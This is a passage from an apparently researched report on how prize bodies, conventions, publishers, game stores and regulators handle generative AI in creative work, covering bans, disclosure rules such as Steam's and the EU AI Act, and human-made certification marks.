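The Nebula Awards commissioner decides such questions, and authors can appeal to a three-person rules committee and then to the board. SFWA accepts that nobody can perfectly determine whether a writer used an LLM, so it relies on authors' statements of good faith.

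### AI inside ordinary software

Bernoff, in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, argues that a ban on all LLM use is impractical because Google Search, Microsoft Word and Grammarly now contain AI. He imagines a writer who asks the AI model Claude to point out her verbal mannerisms and then decides for herself which to remove. Another writer uses no AI but accepts suggestions from an editor who does. That writer might sign a false declaration without knowing it.

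One of Bernoff's readers replied that most of these uses don't require AI. A librarian can say whether a theme is fresh, and an ordinary text search can find a repeated phrase. This is a fair answer about tools that a writer chooses to open, but it doesn't help much with Google, which shows an AI summary before the writer can decline it.

A better rule bans tasks instead of tools, as SFWA's February examples mostly do. If Microsoft adds an LLM to Word, a writer can still use Word under these examples as long as she doesn't let the LLM draft or rewrite her sentences. Allowing trivial amounts of AI would also help. SFWA reports that the Authors Guild's human-authored certificate allows a book to contain a *de minimis* amount of AI (a legal term meaning too small to matter).

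In an open letter that Friedman quotes, the writer Erin Underwood similarly argued that some uses of AI should not affect eligibility while others should decide it, and that a binary rule can't separate them. The December wording deserves this criticism, but a ban on AI-written paragraphs does not, because few writers would include a whole AI-written paragraph by accident.

Kevin McLaughlin, president of the novelists' association NINC, called the amended rule "purely performative" because an author can simply deny using AI. A rule that can't be enforced against authors who lie may still influence honest ones, although the burden then falls entirely on them. It may also change what members think their peers approve of, as the court ruling on same-sex marriage did for Americans.

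### Comic-Con's art show

San Diego Comic-Con, the best-known American comics convention, also reversed its policy in January 2026, banning AI art from its art show. According to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*, the show had accepted AI-generated pictures since at least 2024, provided exhibitors did not sell them, marked them as AI-produced, and named any artist whose style they had asked the software to imitate. The show's coordinator alone decided doubtful cases.

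Tiana Oreglia, a comics and concept artist, was among the first to notice the policy. She wrote to the organisers and alerted friends. Karla Ortiz, who has worked for major film studios, then told her large online following that the convention was giving space to AI users beside artists who had worked hard to be there. Within 24 hours the organisers changed the rule to exclude anything AI had created "either partially or wholly".

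Oreglia says that Glen Wooten, who organises the art show, told her the old conditions were meant to discourage AI submissions by making them impossible to sell. Artists had understood their purpose differently. Wooten seemed strongly opposed to AI but had been unable to change the policy until artists complained loudly.

The new rule is simpler but leaves "partially" undefined. Ortiz describes studios that generate the initial designs with AI and then hire an artist to paint them. The studio's use of AI might make the artist's painting ineligible for exhibition. The ban covers only the art show, a small part of the convention.

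SFWA and Comic-Con both tried to accept AI work within limits and require disclosure, but creators treated the acceptance as an endorsement. An organisation that depends on people who want AI excluded will probably struggle to keep such a compromise. It could at least consult them before publishing one. SFWA's board did so on a large scale only afterwards.

### Wizards of the Coast

Art buyers have a harder task than prize organizers because they must apply their rules to hundreds of pictures and to suppliers they may know little about. Wizards of the Coast, the Hasbro subsidiary that publishes the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, has revised its AI policy repeatedly since 2023, usually after fans noticed something odd in a picture.

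The first trouble came in August 2023 over a forthcoming D&D book, *Glory of the Giants*. O'Brien (2023) reported in *D&D fans turned off by A.I.-generated art* that the publisher, Wizards of the Coast, said it had only just learned that an illustrator who had worked for it for nearly a decade had made some of the art with AI. It told artists not to use AI in their "art creation process". Gizmodo's *Magic* adds that the illustrator had used AI to polish parts of the pictures. Wizards kept working with him but commissioned replacements and republished the book.

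In December fans suspected that AI had been used to make another D&D picture, in which a dwarf seemed to lack a left arm. Wizards of the Coast checked with the artist and said that nobody had used AI, according to GeekWire's *Wizards of the Coast doubles down on generative AI stance*. The company then published a general rule for both D&D and *Magic*. The *Magic* version, in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Magic*, bars contributors from using generative tools "to create final Magic products".

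The word "final" seemed to permit AI sketches, which the August statement had ruled out. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the restriction applied to every part of the creative process. The public wording does not make this clear, though a private handbook given to artists may.

The rule failed within weeks. In January 2024 Wizards advertised new *Magic* cards with a picture that showed them in a steampunk shop. Fans pointed to malformed gauges and light-bulb filaments, and the company replied that humans had created the art. Two days later it deleted the image and admitted that the background, which came from an outside vendor, seemed to contain AI components from a program such as Photoshop, according to PC Gamer's *Wizards of the Coast reverses course, admits to using AI*. The illustrator Dave Rapoza announced that he would no longer work for the company.

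Wizards of the Coast had apparently denied that AI was used without knowing how its supplier had made the picture. Its published rule applied to people contributing to the card game, but this picture was an advertisement. In *An Update on Generative AI Tools and Magic*, the company promised to change how it worked with marketing vendors. GeekWire's *Wizards of the Coast will adjust generative AI policy for Magic* reports that it planned to extend the ban to them. Other buyers could avoid this failure by requiring suppliers to impose the same rule on anyone they hire.

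As of February 2026, Wizards of the Coast's *Generative AI art FAQ* still included the wording about "final" products, although the company also says there that it does not allow generative AI in its art. When somebody reports a picture, staff review it, run detection tools and speak to the artist. In June 2024 the company began a pilot with the detection firm Artistree to build a customised tool, but people are still involved in the decision. The company may stop hiring an artist without announcing why, to protect the artist's privacy and livelihood, so outsiders can't count the breaches.

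The policy does not bind Hasbro's other brands. In October 2026, D&D staff seeking a union contract wrote that Hasbro was pressing for more AI but that Wizards had kept it out of its games (Andariel, 2026, in *D&D et Magic*). They wanted the contract to make Wizards' position binding.

### Contract clauses and professional codes

Publishers have a commercial reason to ask authors whether they used AI. US copyright law does not protect text without a human author, so rivals could freely copy an AI-generated novel. Hachette requires authors to disclose any AI use during the writing process, according to *Recent Publishing Controversy Highlights Companies' Need for AI Use Policies* (Post, 2026).

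The lawyers Post interviewed recommend two further clauses. In a warranty, the author promises that the work is original and infringes nobody's rights. In an indemnity, she agrees to cover the publisher's losses if, for example, somebody sues over copied material. An indemnity can be expensive for an author whose freelance editor secretly used AI, so she should get the editor's written promise that no AI was used before making her own promises to the publisher.

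One of the lawyers, Alan Heimlich, suggests that contracts divide AI uses into those an author may make freely, those that need written approval in advance, and those the publisher forbids. A publisher could put spellchecking in the first group, AI outlines in the second and AI-written scenes in the third. This is clearer than a general ban, and it lets authors ask for permission beforehand instead of having to admit to the use afterwards.

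At least one small publisher already applies its AI ban flexibly. Jenn Grace, founder of Publish Your Purpose, told Post that its author contracts have a clause against AI-generated content, but that the company first asks whether a book is AI-generated or only AI-assisted. An author who read only the clause might not know this.

These clauses mostly protect publishers. The Authors Guild has published model clauses that authors can use to restrict publishers. They require a publisher to get the author's consent before using a book for AI training, or using AI for its translation, audiobook narration or cover art. The model clauses take effect only in signed contracts, which publishers rarely disclose, so their uptake is hard to measure.

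The games publisher Paizo offers some evidence that a contract clause can matter. It makes every artist sign a clause explicitly ruling out AI, and its art director told Carter that the company had caught artists using AI and "responded appropriately". Paizo did not say how many artists it had caught or what it did to them. In November 2026 it supported an artist who denied readers' accusations of using AI in the Paizo book *Feybound*.

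Music organisations have paid more attention to payment and credit than to which tools composers may use. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers in Germany, published an AI charter in 2024 that deals largely with how AI companies should treat and pay creators. The Recording Academy, however, did revise its Grammy eligibility rules in 2023. Only human creators can win, but a song with AI-made elements can compete if the human contribution is meaningful, so a songwriter who generated one backing part with AI might qualify. The Nebula Awards are stricter, and a novel with even one AI-written paragraph can't win.

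### Have submissions changed?

These rules have changed what organisations say and, in a few cases, what they buy or display, but it is much less clear that they have changed what creators submit.

The magazine *Clarkesworld* is one of the few publications to have released counts of AI-generated submissions. Its editor, Neil Clarke, quoted in Locus' *SFWA AI Statement* (2023), said it received more than 500 ChatGPT-generated stories in under twenty days in February 2023, including 50 on the morning it closed to submissions. Closing the submission form kept those stories out more reliably than a rule could have. Rules probably deter established professionals more than unknown submitters, because an illustrator who expects to work with the same art directors for thirty years has far more to lose from disqualification than someone hoping for a quick sale under an unfamiliar name.

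He and Bu found that academic journals' AI policies did not slow the growth of AI text, which is a reason to doubt that such rules work even on professionals. But few of those policies were outright bans like SFWA's, so the comparison is loose.

The evidence from conventions is anecdotal. Organisers at Dragon Con called the police to remove a vendor selling AI art, but Oreglia told 404 Media that she had seen more AI art at conventions generally. At Fan Expo San Francisco, which had no ban as far as she knew, she saw it in the dealers' hall but none in the area where artists sell their own work. Artists there may have been following an unwritten norm, though she spent most of the event at her own table and may have missed some AI art.

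The staff letter at Wizards is better evidence about the work a buyer publishes. The staff who wrote it were in dispute with management and had an obvious reason to mention any AI they knew of in the games. But they might not know how every freelancer works, and repeated public embarrassments may have influenced the company more than the wording of its rule.

Outsiders exposed the AI use in the *Magic* advertisement, just as readers and a reporter exposed it in *Shy Girl* before Hachette withdrew the book. Fans spotted it in the advertisement by looking for visual mistakes, which image generators now make less often. Fewer scandals could therefore mean that artists are obeying the rules or that nobody can tell when they break them.

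Organisations could collect better evidence themselves. SCBWI has told members to remove AI-generated content from its bookshop and gallery by 31 December 2026, and it could count the items they take down. SFWA could publish the number of nominees who disclose AI use each year, although a count of zero could mean either that no nominees used AI or that those who did failed to disclose it.

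## Requiring disclosure of AI use

A writer who admits to using an LLM can't win a Nebula Award. Most shops and lawmakers have chosen a milder rule that lets creators use AI if they disclose it. Audiences can then decide whether to accept AI-assisted work, but the rule depends heavily on the honesty of creators, who often have the most to lose by disclosing how they made it.

### Choices in designing a disclosure rule

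Anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to decide which uses of AI it covers. A rule that covers any use at any stage, like that of the Nebula Awards, is simple to state but soon applies to nearly everyone. Limiting disclosure to AI material that reaches the audience makes the rule easier to follow, but an illustrator who paints over an AI sketch would not have to disclose it.

The drafter of a disclosure rule also has to decide who must disclose. Creators know their own methods best, while a publisher may not know which tools a freelancer used. The company behind an image generator can build a mark into every file so that disclosure doesn't depend on the creator's honesty, though a screenshot may remove the mark.

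A disclosure can go to the public or only to the platform. Private disclosure spares honest users of AI the disclosure penalty and lets the platform count AI works, but buyers learn nothing from it. Either kind can be a ticked box or a description of what the AI did. A tick alone doesn't distinguish a game with one AI-generated poster on a wall from a game whose art is all AI-generated.

Finally, somebody has to check the statements, or decide not to. Most schemes begin with self-attestation and differ in what happens next.

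### Steam, Amazon and the EU AI Act

Valve runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, which contain much illustration, writing and music. Since January 2024, it has required developers to describe their AI use in a survey before release. According to Valve's *Content Survey* instructions for developers, staff compare the answers with the game and its store page. Developers whose games generate content with AI during play must also explain how they stop the AI from producing anything illegal. Valve shows shoppers much of each disclosure.

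Since September 2023, authors using Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, must tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish a book or republish an edited one. Text that AI wrote counts as AI-generated even after heavy editing. Authors do not have to disclose using AI to correct their own sentences or to brainstorm. Amazon does not share these disclosures with shoppers.

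The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can read. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the marking duty now covers both old and new generators.

People and companies that use AI professionally have a separate duty to tell the public when an image, video or recording is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles real people, places or events and could pass for genuine. If the work is evidently artistic or fictional, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil it. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

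Most creative work therefore needs no visible label under EU law. A fantasy novel needs none because it does not inform the public in the Act's sense, and a painting of a dragon needs none because it resembles nothing real. A song that convincingly imitates a living singer probably does need a label. A newspaper can avoid labelling an AI-written article by having an editor review it and taking responsibility for it.

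| Choice | Steam | Kindle Direct Publishing | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI content that players see or hear, or that appears in marketing | AI-generated text, images or translations | Generators' output (hidden mark); deepfakes and some informative text (visible label) |
| Who declares | The developer | The author or publisher | The generator's supplier (mark); the professional user (label) |
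| Who finds out | Valve and shoppers | Amazon | Anyone with software that reads the mark; the audience |
| Detail | A description in the developer's own words | The kinds of content that AI produced | That AI generated or altered the content |
| Checking | Staff compare the survey with the game | Amazon relies mainly on the author's word | National authorities can investigate and fine |

Suppose an author writes a fantasy novel herself, has a chatbot correct the grammar and uses an AI image generator to make a dragon for the cover. She must tell Amazon about the dragon but not about the grammar corrections, and her readers won't hear about either. In the EU, the image generator's supplier must mark the file as AI-generated, but she doesn't have to add a visible label for readers. If she makes a game with the same dragon on the title screen, she must disclose it to Valve, which can tell every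 shopper.

### Growth on Steam under a narrower rule

Valve's original instructions covered art, sound, code and anything else developers made with AI's help. The company rewrote them in January 2026, and GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the new text as saying that efficiency gains from AI-powered tools are "not the focus". The rule now covers content that ships with the game and players consume, such as artwork, sound, story and translation. It also covers AI-generated marketing material, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form to specify that it's focused on AI*.

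The change exempts a programmer who used a coding assistant. It is less helpful to an art team that worked from AI-generated concept pictures, because the finished art may follow the pictures closely even though they never ship. Crystal Dynamics caused an outcry when it disclosed that it had used AI in developing its remake of *Tomb Raider*, although it described everything in the finished game as human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that, if that description is accurate, the January rule didn't require the disclosure.

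Disclosures have nevertheless multiplied. Ichiro Lambe, who worked on Valve's experimental Steam Labs, found about 1,000 disclosing titles in 2024 and 7,818 in July 2025. The later count included just under a fifth of the games released so far that year, according to PC Gamer's *The boffin behind Valve's Steam Labs says the number of Steam releases*. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, a count from an independent database, gives these shares of released games:

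| Year of release | Games with an AI disclosure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 11.2% |
| 2025 | 20.1% |
| 2026, to early December | 41.0% |

A community count in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) puts the share for October 2026 at almost half.

More AI content, more honesty and stricter checking could each have caused the rise. The share doubled even though narrowing the rule should have reduced the number of disclosures, so AI content has probably spread a good deal. Checking may also have contributed. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) cites Valve's statement of 3 November 2026 that its reviewers check before release whether developers have properly disclosed AI use. But reviewers see only the finished picture, and nobody knows how many developers should have disclosed AI use and didn't.

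The disclosures vary in usefulness. We Love It's *AI Disclosures* sorts 18,364 released games by what they used AI for. Of these, 65.6% used it for two-dimensional images, 28.9% for marketing art, 17.2% for music and 13.6% for writing. About 6% of the developers name no particular use. A shopper who cares only about music can often find out whether a game used AI for it, which she could not learn from a plain "made with AI" tag.

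### Do labelled games get worse reviews?

Steam also publishes players' reviews, which seem to offer a test of the disclosure penalty in a real market. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) found that the median share of positive reviews was 85.9% for 86 games that disclosed AI use and 97.8% for 54 games that did not.

That gap can't be attributed to disclosing AI use, because the 54 games were unusually well liked. All had more than 80% positive reviews, which would be very unlikely in a random selection of Steam games. Madanamootoo and Alla, who took their groups from another study's data, consider 85.9% typical of independent games. If they are right, an ordinary game without a label might also score about 86%, and the gap would be 11.9 points even if no player had read a disclosure. Their statistical test rules out chance, but it can't correct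 for an unrepresentative selection of games.

Even a fairer sample would not isolate the label's effect, because developers who use AI art may have smaller budgets or less time, and the art itself may be worse. The experiments on stories avoided this problem by showing readers the same text under different labels. Madanamootoo and Alla treat 11.9 points as an upper limit on the label's effect, but even that is uncertain, because some of the 54 games may contain undisclosed AI, which could have narrowed the gap. A better test would compare each game's reviews before and after its developer added a disclosure. The same data include 80 older games that added one after release.

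In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) analysed 508,192 English-language reviews. They compared games that disclose AI use with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which designers write rules that produce levels or landscapes automatically. Reviewers recommended the AI-disclosing games 68.4% of the time and the procedural ones 86.3%.

Much of the difference came from free games. The gap in recommendation rates was 8 points among paid games (78.9% versus 86.9%) and 33 points among free ones (50.1% versus 83.1%). Some gap remained after Bazzaz and Cooper adjusted for price, playing time and whether the game was still unfinished. But they had no independent measure of each game's quality, so the remaining gap mixes dislike of AI with dislike of bad games.

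By a rough estimate from their figures, open objection to AI explains about one point of the 17.9-point gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI-disclosing games mention generative AI, and 49.5% of those recommend the game. Without those reviews, the overall recommendation rate would have been about 69.3% instead of 68.4%. Other reviewers may have disliked the AI content without mentioning it.

Bazzaz, Cooper and their helpers also coded 600 reviews that mention AI, deliberately favoring negative ones. Some players voted against games they had enjoyed, as a protest. Others checked the developer's statement against the game. One developer claimed to have used AI pictures only for reference and inspiration, but a reviewer had noticed hands with the wrong number of fingers. Another player used archived web pages to disprove a developer's claim that it had always been transparent. These checks give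 Valve some free enforcement, but they also make honest disclosures grounds for suspicion when they are vague.

The data behind the 11.9-point gap came from a project that Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) report in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*. They searched negative reviews for words such as "generative", "stolen" and "soulless". The rate was 22.3% for games with an AI label and 17.2% for games without one. The rate for labelled games could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower to 13 points higher than for unlabelled games, so labelled games may attract no more of this criticism. Only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to include, and players also call games soulless for reasons unrelated to AI.

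These studies don't show whether the label itself lowers a game's reviews. The experiments described earlier are better evidence on that question.

### Newspapers rarely disclose

Journalists seldom face a check comparable to the survey that Valve makes Steam developers answer before they can sell anything. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated.

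The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. He and Bu found that disclosure was similarly rare in academic journals.

Russell and colleagues also report that 94.0% of publishers did not disclose AI use, but that figure counts newspapers with no public policy allowing AI. Of these, 186 had no public AI policy and two prohibited AI. A newspaper with a permissive policy can still leave every article unlabelled, and one that bans AI may believe it has nothing to disclose. At most 12 of the 200 newspapers had a public rule requiring disclosure, so the audit mainly records what journalists do without one.

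At these rates, a missing label barely changes the chance that an article used AI. Of 1,000 articles, about 91 used AI. If 3.5% of those disclose it, 3 are labelled and 88 are not. The 909 human-written articles have no label either, so 88 of the 997 unlabelled articles, or 8.8%, used AI. Before looking for a label, a reader would have put the chance at 9.1%.

| Share of AI articles that carry a label | AI articles without a label | All articles without a label | Chance that an unlabelled article used AI |
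|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, as in the audit | 88 | 997 | 8.8% |
| Two-thirds | 30 | 939 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 9 | 918 | 1.0% |

These percentages include articles that mix human and AI writing. The chance is about 5% for wholly AI-generated articles. Pangram's false alarms hardly affect the result, since it wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand human-written articles, according to the estimates Russell and colleagues cite.

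The disclosure rate is less certain because taking one article from each newspaper gives little weight to chains that publish many labelled AI articles. Advance Publications, for example, discloses AI in weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather coverage for AI use. The true share of AI articles with a label could be well above 3.5%.

The newspaper that published an article is a better clue to whether AI was used than the absence of a label. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, it flagged about 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles in the same summer, and most of the opinion writers it flagged were guests. Russell and colleagues suggest asking contributors for a statement about AI use when they submit a piece.

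Even an honest reporter can't disclose AI use she doesn't know about. One article in the *Calexico Chronicle* appeared to be human-written except for a quotation, which the person quoted had probably produced with AI.

### What readers, writers and clients expect

In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short descriptions of writing situations and asked whether the writer should disclose AI use. People who answered from a reader's perspective said yes more often than those who answered from a writer's.

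People thought disclosure more necessary when the writer couldn't have replaced the AI's contribution with her own work, and when a lot of AI text went directly into the final version. The writer's effort made no significant difference. The purpose of the text didn't either, overall, so people don't seem to exempt fiction. These answers fit a rule like Steam's present one, which covers what reaches the audience, better than one that covers every stage of the work.

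When a writer let the AI take the lead instead of steering it, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less necessary. If people behave as they answered, schemes that rely on writers' consciences will work poorly in some of the cases where readers most want disclosure, because writers will feel least obliged to disclose. However, the situations were hypothetical, and nobody's income depended on the answer.

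*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, a study based on interviews and surveys, found that freelancers often disclosed AI use only when a client asked, because they assumed clients could already recognise it. Clients were far less confident that they could, and wanted freelancers to volunteer the information. Many clients had no clear policy on AI, and freelancers misjudged what clients expected.

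Some creators don't disclose AI use because they misunderstand what the client wants to know, and the client can easily clear this up. An illustrator has much less room to guess wrong when the art director writes "tell us which parts of the final file you generated" in the brief than when the art director doesn't mention disclosure.

### The incentive to conceal

Clearer instructions won't help when a creator understands the rule and expects to lose money by following it. Two illustrators might generate their backgrounds with the same software. One discloses this and loses a few clients, while the other says nothing, keeps her clients and perhaps gains some of those her rival lost. Buyers who avoid labelled work to support human artists therefore give some of their money to people who conceal their AI use.

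Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed for using AI damages trust more than admitting it voluntarily, so concealment is a gamble. The novelist in the earlier example would lose 75 of her 1,000 expected sales by disclosing, so she could expect to sell more by staying silent unless the chance of exposure was above 25%.

A platform can change those odds by removing books with false declarations. She could then lose all 1,000 sales if exposed, so she would expect to sell more by being honest once the chance of exposure passed 75/1,000, or 7.5%. This deterrent works only if the platform can establish that she used AI. Removal could also wipe out the sales of an author whose cover designer lied to her.

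Amazon's approach instead removes most of what an author loses by disclosing AI use. If shoppers never see her declaration, she has little reason to make a false one, unless she suspects that Amazon will publish it later or rank her book lower. This design is therefore the most likely to get honest answers, but it also gives readers the least information.

The EU's marking duty avoids the creator's dilemma by requiring the AI generator's supplier to mark its output. But most readers and viewers will never use software to check a file for a mark, and someone determined to hide AI use can try to remove the mark.

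### If nearly everyone uses AI

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, whose online shop competes with Steam, wants game shops to drop AI labels. In November 2025 he argued that the label makes no sense for them because AI will play a part in "nearly all future production", according to GamesRadar+'s *Opposing Steam's AI disclosures, Epic CEO Tim Sweeney says game stores should*. In June 2026 he called the label a "Scarlet Letter" that attracts people who want to kill the game. He said developers must either accept that or give up tools that make them far more productive, and probably lose to competitors who use them.

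These two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a label that gave buyers no information could hardly ruin a game. Sweeney could reply that the label does harm now and will become pointless later, and the growth in disclosures makes that at least plausible. A player who refuses every labelled game already gives up nearly half of new releases. If more players decide that this is too much to give up, developers who disclose AI use should lose fewer buyers.

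GamesRadar+'s *Valve artist says that's "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients* reports that Ayi Sánchez, an artist at Valve, compared removing the label to selling food without a list of ingredients. The comparison works because an ingredient can be common and still matter to buyers. Timothy Geigner, in Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* (2026), agrees with Sweeney that players shouldn't prejudge every game that used AI, but he thinks withholding information from paying customers is the wrong way to prevent that. He also notes that Sweeney has an interest in the matter, since his company, Epic, is building AI into the next version of Unreal Engine, its game-making software.

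Sweeney's objection is strong against a yes-or-no tag but much weaker against a description of how a game used AI. Even if every game used AI somewhere, players could still want to know whether a composer wrote the score or a model generated it. Sweeney accepts AI labels at art exhibitions, where they concern authorship, and in marketplaces that license digital content, where buyers need to understand the rights. Illustrators and composers could fairly answer that games are full of their work, so authorship matters there too. If AI-free games become rare, shoppers will learn more from a mark on those games than from a warning on all the others.

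## Certifying work as made by people

Creators may lose sales if they admit to using AI, which is the main weakness of disclosure rules. A scheme that marks books, pictures or songs as human-made avoids this weakness, because creators who used no AI lose nothing by saying so. The problem with such a scheme is that people who did use AI may want the mark too.

### How a certification mark works

The name LG on a dishwasher is an ordinary trademark that identifies the company behind the product. The Energy Star logo on the same machine is a certification mark, which shows that the dishwasher meets the energy standard of a US government agency that doesn't make dishwashers itself. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Certification mark applications* gives this example. The owner of a certification mark sets the criteria, licenses the logo to sellers whose goods meet them, and can take legal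 action against anyone who uses it without permission.

*Regulations governing use of certification mark* (1994), part of Britain's Trade Marks Act, requires an applicant for a certification mark to file rules covering who may use it, how the owner will test goods and supervise use, and any fees. The UK Intellectual Property Office's guide, *Certification and collective marks*, adds that the owner can't trade in the kind of goods it certifies, must license the mark to anyone who can show that their goods qualify, and can't charge fees so high that they restrict competition.

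A certification mark shifts the work of labelling from people who use AI to people who don't, who must fill in forms and sometimes pay a fee. Many people find this backwards, and the Authors Guild partly agrees. The Guild says in its *Human Authored FAQ* that it has pressed for compulsory labels on AI-generated content since 2023. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, calls the human-made mark "the next best solution" in Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026).

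The mark does have one advantage over an AI label. A seller who leaves off the label can claim to have misunderstood the rule, but printing an unearned logo on a cover is a false statement to every buyer, and the logo's owner can sue.

### The Authors Guild's scheme

The Guild launched Human Authored for its members in January 2025, at first only for books by a single author. Somers (2026), in *Authors Guild Officially Launches Human Authored Certification Program*, dates the public opening to 3 March 2026. Anyone whose book comes out in the US can now apply, and the Guild planned to sell certificates to publishers in batches from that month. An author who isn't a member goes through these steps:

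1. She creates an account and proves her identity to Veriff, an outside verification company.
2. She enters the book's details and pays $10.
3. She signs a licence agreement promising that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text.
4. She receives a registration number and downloads the logo, which can go on the cover, the copyright page and advertisements for that book.
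5. The Guild lists the book in a public database, where readers can check the logo.

Members are exempt from the identity check and the fee. Authors need special permission to certify more than ten titles a year. Each co-author must sign, and a translation or an audiobook narration needs its own certificate.

The identity check confirms who the author is but doesn't show how she wrote the book. It mainly helps the Guild know whom to pursue if she lied. The Guild does not examine manuscripts, because it knows of no reliable test for AI text.

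The certificate covers only the text of the book. An author may use AI to suggest a title, compile an index or correct spelling, but not to rewrite whole sentences. The Guild also tells authors not to put the logo on an AI-generated cover, even though the certificate doesn't cover artwork.

The use of AI for planning has caused more trouble. When the Authors Guild announced the public opening, its terms expressly allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining. After authors objected, the Guild accepted that this wording could cover detailed outlines that replace human creativity and removed it, as it explains in *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. The Guild now accepts such uses only "at a very high level", and says that letting AI develop characters and plot is outside the spirit of the scheme. But the revised definition still refers only to the text, so it is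 unclear whether an author who wrote up a chatbot's plot in her own words would break the terms.

An author who certifies an AI-written book breaks her licence, infringes the trademark and may be defrauding her readers. The Guild says it can demand that she stop, ask retailers to remove the book, or sue. It needs at least one staff member to watch for misuse, and it asks authors and readers to report any they find.

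### The British and Canadian versions

The Society of Authors launched a British version in March 2026, in partnership with the Guild. According to the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026), the service is free and the label goes on the back cover. Members of the Society sign a declaration and can register books published from 2020 onwards. The Writers' Union of Canada launched a scheme for its own members in November, limited to books by one author. Non-members can't use either scheme, even if their books meet every criterion. In this respect, both schemes resemble what trademark offices call a collective mark, which shows that a seller belongs to an organisation.

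The three schemes share a name, but their standards differ slightly. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists brainstorming and outlining with AI as acceptable. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, a law firm's summary, reports that the British scheme also permits brainstorming. A novelist who had a chatbot outline her book would qualify in Canada, but the American guild would say she had gone against the purpose of its mark.

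In *Should we label books as written by humans?*, Ella Waring (2026) calls the British allowance for using AI in planning "deeply disturbing". She cites University of Cambridge research in which 33% of authors said they had used AI for their novels, mostly in "non-creative" ways. A ban on every use would therefore shut out many authors who write all their own sentences. However, readers who care where the plot came from learn little from the looser rule.

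### Checking how a book was written

Books By People, a British start-up, checks more than a signature and uses a stricter definition of human writing. Rare Book Monthly quotes it as requiring that "structure, voice and character development originate from the author", with AI allowed only for tasks such as spelling and formatting.

When it started in October 2025, the company certified whole publishers. It read sample titles and reviewed their editorial practices, according to Publishers Weekly's *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025 Identity Stamps* (2025). Four independent British publishers signed up as founding partners: Galley Beggar Press, Snowbooks, Bluemoose Books and Scorpius Books. Galley Beggar planned to publish the first book with the stamp, Gonzalo C. Garcia's *Telenovela*, that November.

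Sampling is a weak way to find a single AI-written book. If a publisher brings out 30 titles a year and a reviewer reads three at random, the reviewer has a 90% chance of missing a single AI-written novel among them. Books By People now reviews each title, according to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI world*. It looks at the manuscript's history, accounts of how the author created the book, and the results of what it calls "signature analysis". A certified book gets an identification number and a QR code that leads to a public directory, and publishers can include its certification status in the data they send to shops.

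Esme Dennys, the company's co-founder, rejects AI-detection software as too easy to fool and too prone to mistakes. Drafts are better evidence because most novelists produce them anyway and a careless cheat won't have any, though a more careful one could ask an AI model to generate a sequence of them. No public test has measured how often the company's reviewers would notice.

Publishers apply for free and then pay an annual fee based on how many titles they publish, according to Books By People's *Become a Certified Publisher*. The fee pays for a real review, but it also means that the company earns its income from the publishers it judges, as financial auditors do. The Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026) shows that the registrar provisionally accepted the company's certification rules in July 2026, subject to any opposition. The company now describes the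 rules as approved, but approval of the rules does not mean that officials have checked any book.

### Music and visual art

Human-made work is harder to define in music, because software has corrected musicians' performances for decades. Jeffrey Anthony runs the Musical Form Institute, whose Certificate of Embodied Production is for recordings made without generative AI, pitch correction or grid correction (moving notes onto an exact beat). He argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) that all three take decisions about the final sound away from the performers.

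This standard is clear, but it doesn't test what many listeners want to know. A singer who wrote and performed every note would fail if her producer tuned one phrase. The certificate may suit folk or jazz players who already record without tuning, but it would exclude much of modern pop.

Cynthia Zhu proposed that the distributors DistroKid, CD Baby and TuneCore add a human-made checkbox to their upload forms. She expected enforcement to cost almost nothing, since the declaration would be part of the musician's contract. Anthony replied that a distributor that accuses a customer of lying needs evidence, an appeals process and perhaps lawyers, and that a banned musician can move to a distributor that doesn't ask whether people made the music. He is promoting his own certificate, but both points seem right.

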